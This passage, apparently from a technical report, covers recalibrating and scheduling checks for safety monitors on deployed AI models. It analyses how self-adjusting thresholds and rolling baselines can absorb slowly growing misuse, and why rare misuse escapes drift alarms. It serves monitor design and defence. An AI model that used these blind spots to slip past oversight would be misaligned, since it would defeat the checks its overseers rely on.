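| Any change to the weights, including quantization | Labelled test set on the new model |
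| New serving software or hardware | Replay of stored prompts |
| New product or customer group | False-positive rate and recall in that group |
| Drift alarm on live traffic | Replay, then labels for a sample of recent inputs |
| Alarm rate rises or falls | Labels for a sample of inputs near the threshold |

Event-triggered checks allow a much faster response than scheduled checks alone. In the earlier example, a shift in scores raised daily false alarms from 10,000 to about 48,000. If such shifts occur at random and the operator checks every 90 days, the wrong threshold will stay in use for 45 days on average and cause 1.7 million extra false alarms. A detection delay of 16 hours would reduce that to about 25,000. Scheduled checks are still useful for catching slow changes and broken detectors that never raise an alarm.

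A drift alarm doesn't always call for a new threshold. *DriftGuard* (2026), which monitors toxicity classifiers, warns that a statistically detectable shift may not reduce safety at all. The operator can check by labelling some recent traffic, but human labels are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from another model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

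error rate = rate from model labels on the large sample + (rate from human labels − rate from model labels) on the small sample

Suppose a monitor's error rate on 10,000 inputs is 2% according to the model's labels. On 200 other inputs, the rate is 4% according to human labels and 3% according to the model's. The model's labels underestimate the rate by 1 percentage point on those 200 inputs, so the corrected estimate for the monitor is 2% + 1% = 3%. The system raises an alarm only if the error rate exceeds its original value by more than a set tolerance, after allowing for uncertainty in both. It uses labels and outputs, so it can test any monitor whose decisions people can judge.

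*Regime-Conditional Verification* also requires updated probes to pass a test before they go into service. The operator runs them on fresh examples in the same proportions as current traffic, and accepts the update only if recall has not fallen, and wrongful blocking has not risen, by more than limits chosen in advance. The paper's drift alarm detected ten new attack campaigns, but only after attacks had reached a median of 11.5% of traffic. Rare misuse, such as one request in 100,000, barely changes overall traffic, so the monitor itself would have to catch it, not the drift alarm.

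### A schedule for 20 monitors

Suppose a company runs 20 monitors on one model and fine-tunes the model every month. The table gives the estimated number of times a year someone has to check a monitor.

| Event | Checks per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fine-tunes | 240 | 20 monitors × 12 |
| Unexpected serving changes | 17 | Assumes the 0.86 a year measured on commercial endpoints |
| Real changes in traffic | 40 | Assumes two a year for each monitor |
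| False drift alarms | 9 | Hourly CUSUM in one direction with a limit of 8 |
| Total | 306 | |

Running 100,000 benign prompts after each fine-tune takes little compute because all 20 monitors can read the same activations. These runs total 1.2 million prompts a year, about 12% of one day's traffic on a service with ten million requests a day.

Human review takes much more time. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, 100 of the 100,000 calibration inputs lie above the threshold. At five minutes each, reading them all to remove real attacks takes 8.3 hours per monitor. For 306 checks, that is about 2,550 hours a year, more than one full-time job. Lowering the CUSUM limit from 8 to 5 would raise the number of false drift alarms from nine to 187 a year and add almost 1,500 hours of review.

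A quick test on stored, labelled prompts can reduce this work. In Shire and Kim's tests, the false-positive rate doubled or halved in 11 of 18 cases. If the same share applied here, about 147 of the 240 checks after fine-tunes would lead to a full recalibration, saving about 775 hours compared with recalibrating every time. If Duan's 43% rate of large AUROC losses under LoRA applied each month, the company would also need to make about 104 monitor repairs a year. Both rates come from small sets of open models, so the company should replace them with its own rates after the first few updates.

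Monthly recalibration on fresh traffic means this company doesn't need a separate calendar check. A company that rarely changes its model could recalibrate every three months instead, though that interval is a judgement about cost, not a measured optimum.

### When automatic recalibration absorbs a harmful change

An operator might want to avoid all this work by letting the threshold adjust itself. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule:

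new threshold = old threshold + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 if the latest input raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η controls how fast the threshold moves. The threshold rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each input that doesn't raise one. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate will be α, however the traffic changes.

But harmful traffic can push the threshold up, just as unnoticed attacks in a calibration sample do. Suppose misuse slowly grows from almost nothing to 5% of requests, and every harmful request scores higher than every benign one. A threshold continually adjusted to flag 0.1% of traffic will end up catching only 0.1/5, or 2%, of the misuse, while the alarm rate stays on target. A fixed threshold would flag about 5% of traffic, making the increase obvious.

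Atarmla shows that alarms give little evidence of drift under the self-adjusting rule. If all scores jump by δ, the rule produces about δ/η extra alarms in total, however long the shift lasts. With η = 0.05, a jump of two standard deviations causes 40 extra alarms, after which the rate returns to normal. If scores instead rise steadily by c per input, the alarm rate becomes α + c/η. For a target of 0.1%, a rise of five standard deviations spread over ten million requests would increase the rate only to 0.101%.

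The alarm rate of such a monitor varies less than ordinary sampling theory predicts, because the threshold adjusts to offset any excess alarms. In simulations with a 10% target, a steady drift raised the alarm rate by 1.2 percentage points. A limit based on the rate's actual variation detected this drift in all 40 runs, while one based on ordinary sampling theory never did. Using the actual variation makes moderately slow changes easier to detect, but a slow enough change will still go undetected.

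No formula can always separate normal drift from a harmful change using the scores alone. Suppose the monitor must tolerate normal drift of up to 0.1 a week in either direction. If normal scores are falling by 0.1 a week and a harmful change adds 0.2 a week, the observed rise of 0.1 a week looks exactly like normal drift. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports the same problem in simulated groups of AI agents, using embeddings of their responses. Fixed baselines raised alarms when agents learned legitimately, while rolling baselines absorbed harmful changes that came slowly enough. CUSUM with a rolling baseline doesn't remove the problem, because the baseline still moves with the change.

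Keeping a frozen copy of the original baseline helps catch slow drift, as it does with personal baselines. Suppose the average score rises by 0.2 standard deviations a month and the operator accepts any change below 0.3 from the previous month. Every monthly check passes, but after a year the score has risen by 2.4 standard deviations. If the operator also compares each month with the original baseline and reviews any change of 1 standard deviation or more, they will review the drift in the fifth month.

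An operator who uses a baseline of activations also needs to keep the old model. Running a small sample of current traffic through the old model each week shows how much the traffic has changed since launch. If customers forbid storing their requests, the operator has to do this while the requests are still in memory.

The operator should also keep a fixed set of known attacks and measure recall on it before accepting any new threshold. In the example where misuse grew to 5% of traffic, recall on similar stored attacks would have fallen from 100% to about 2%, even though the alarm rate stayed the same.
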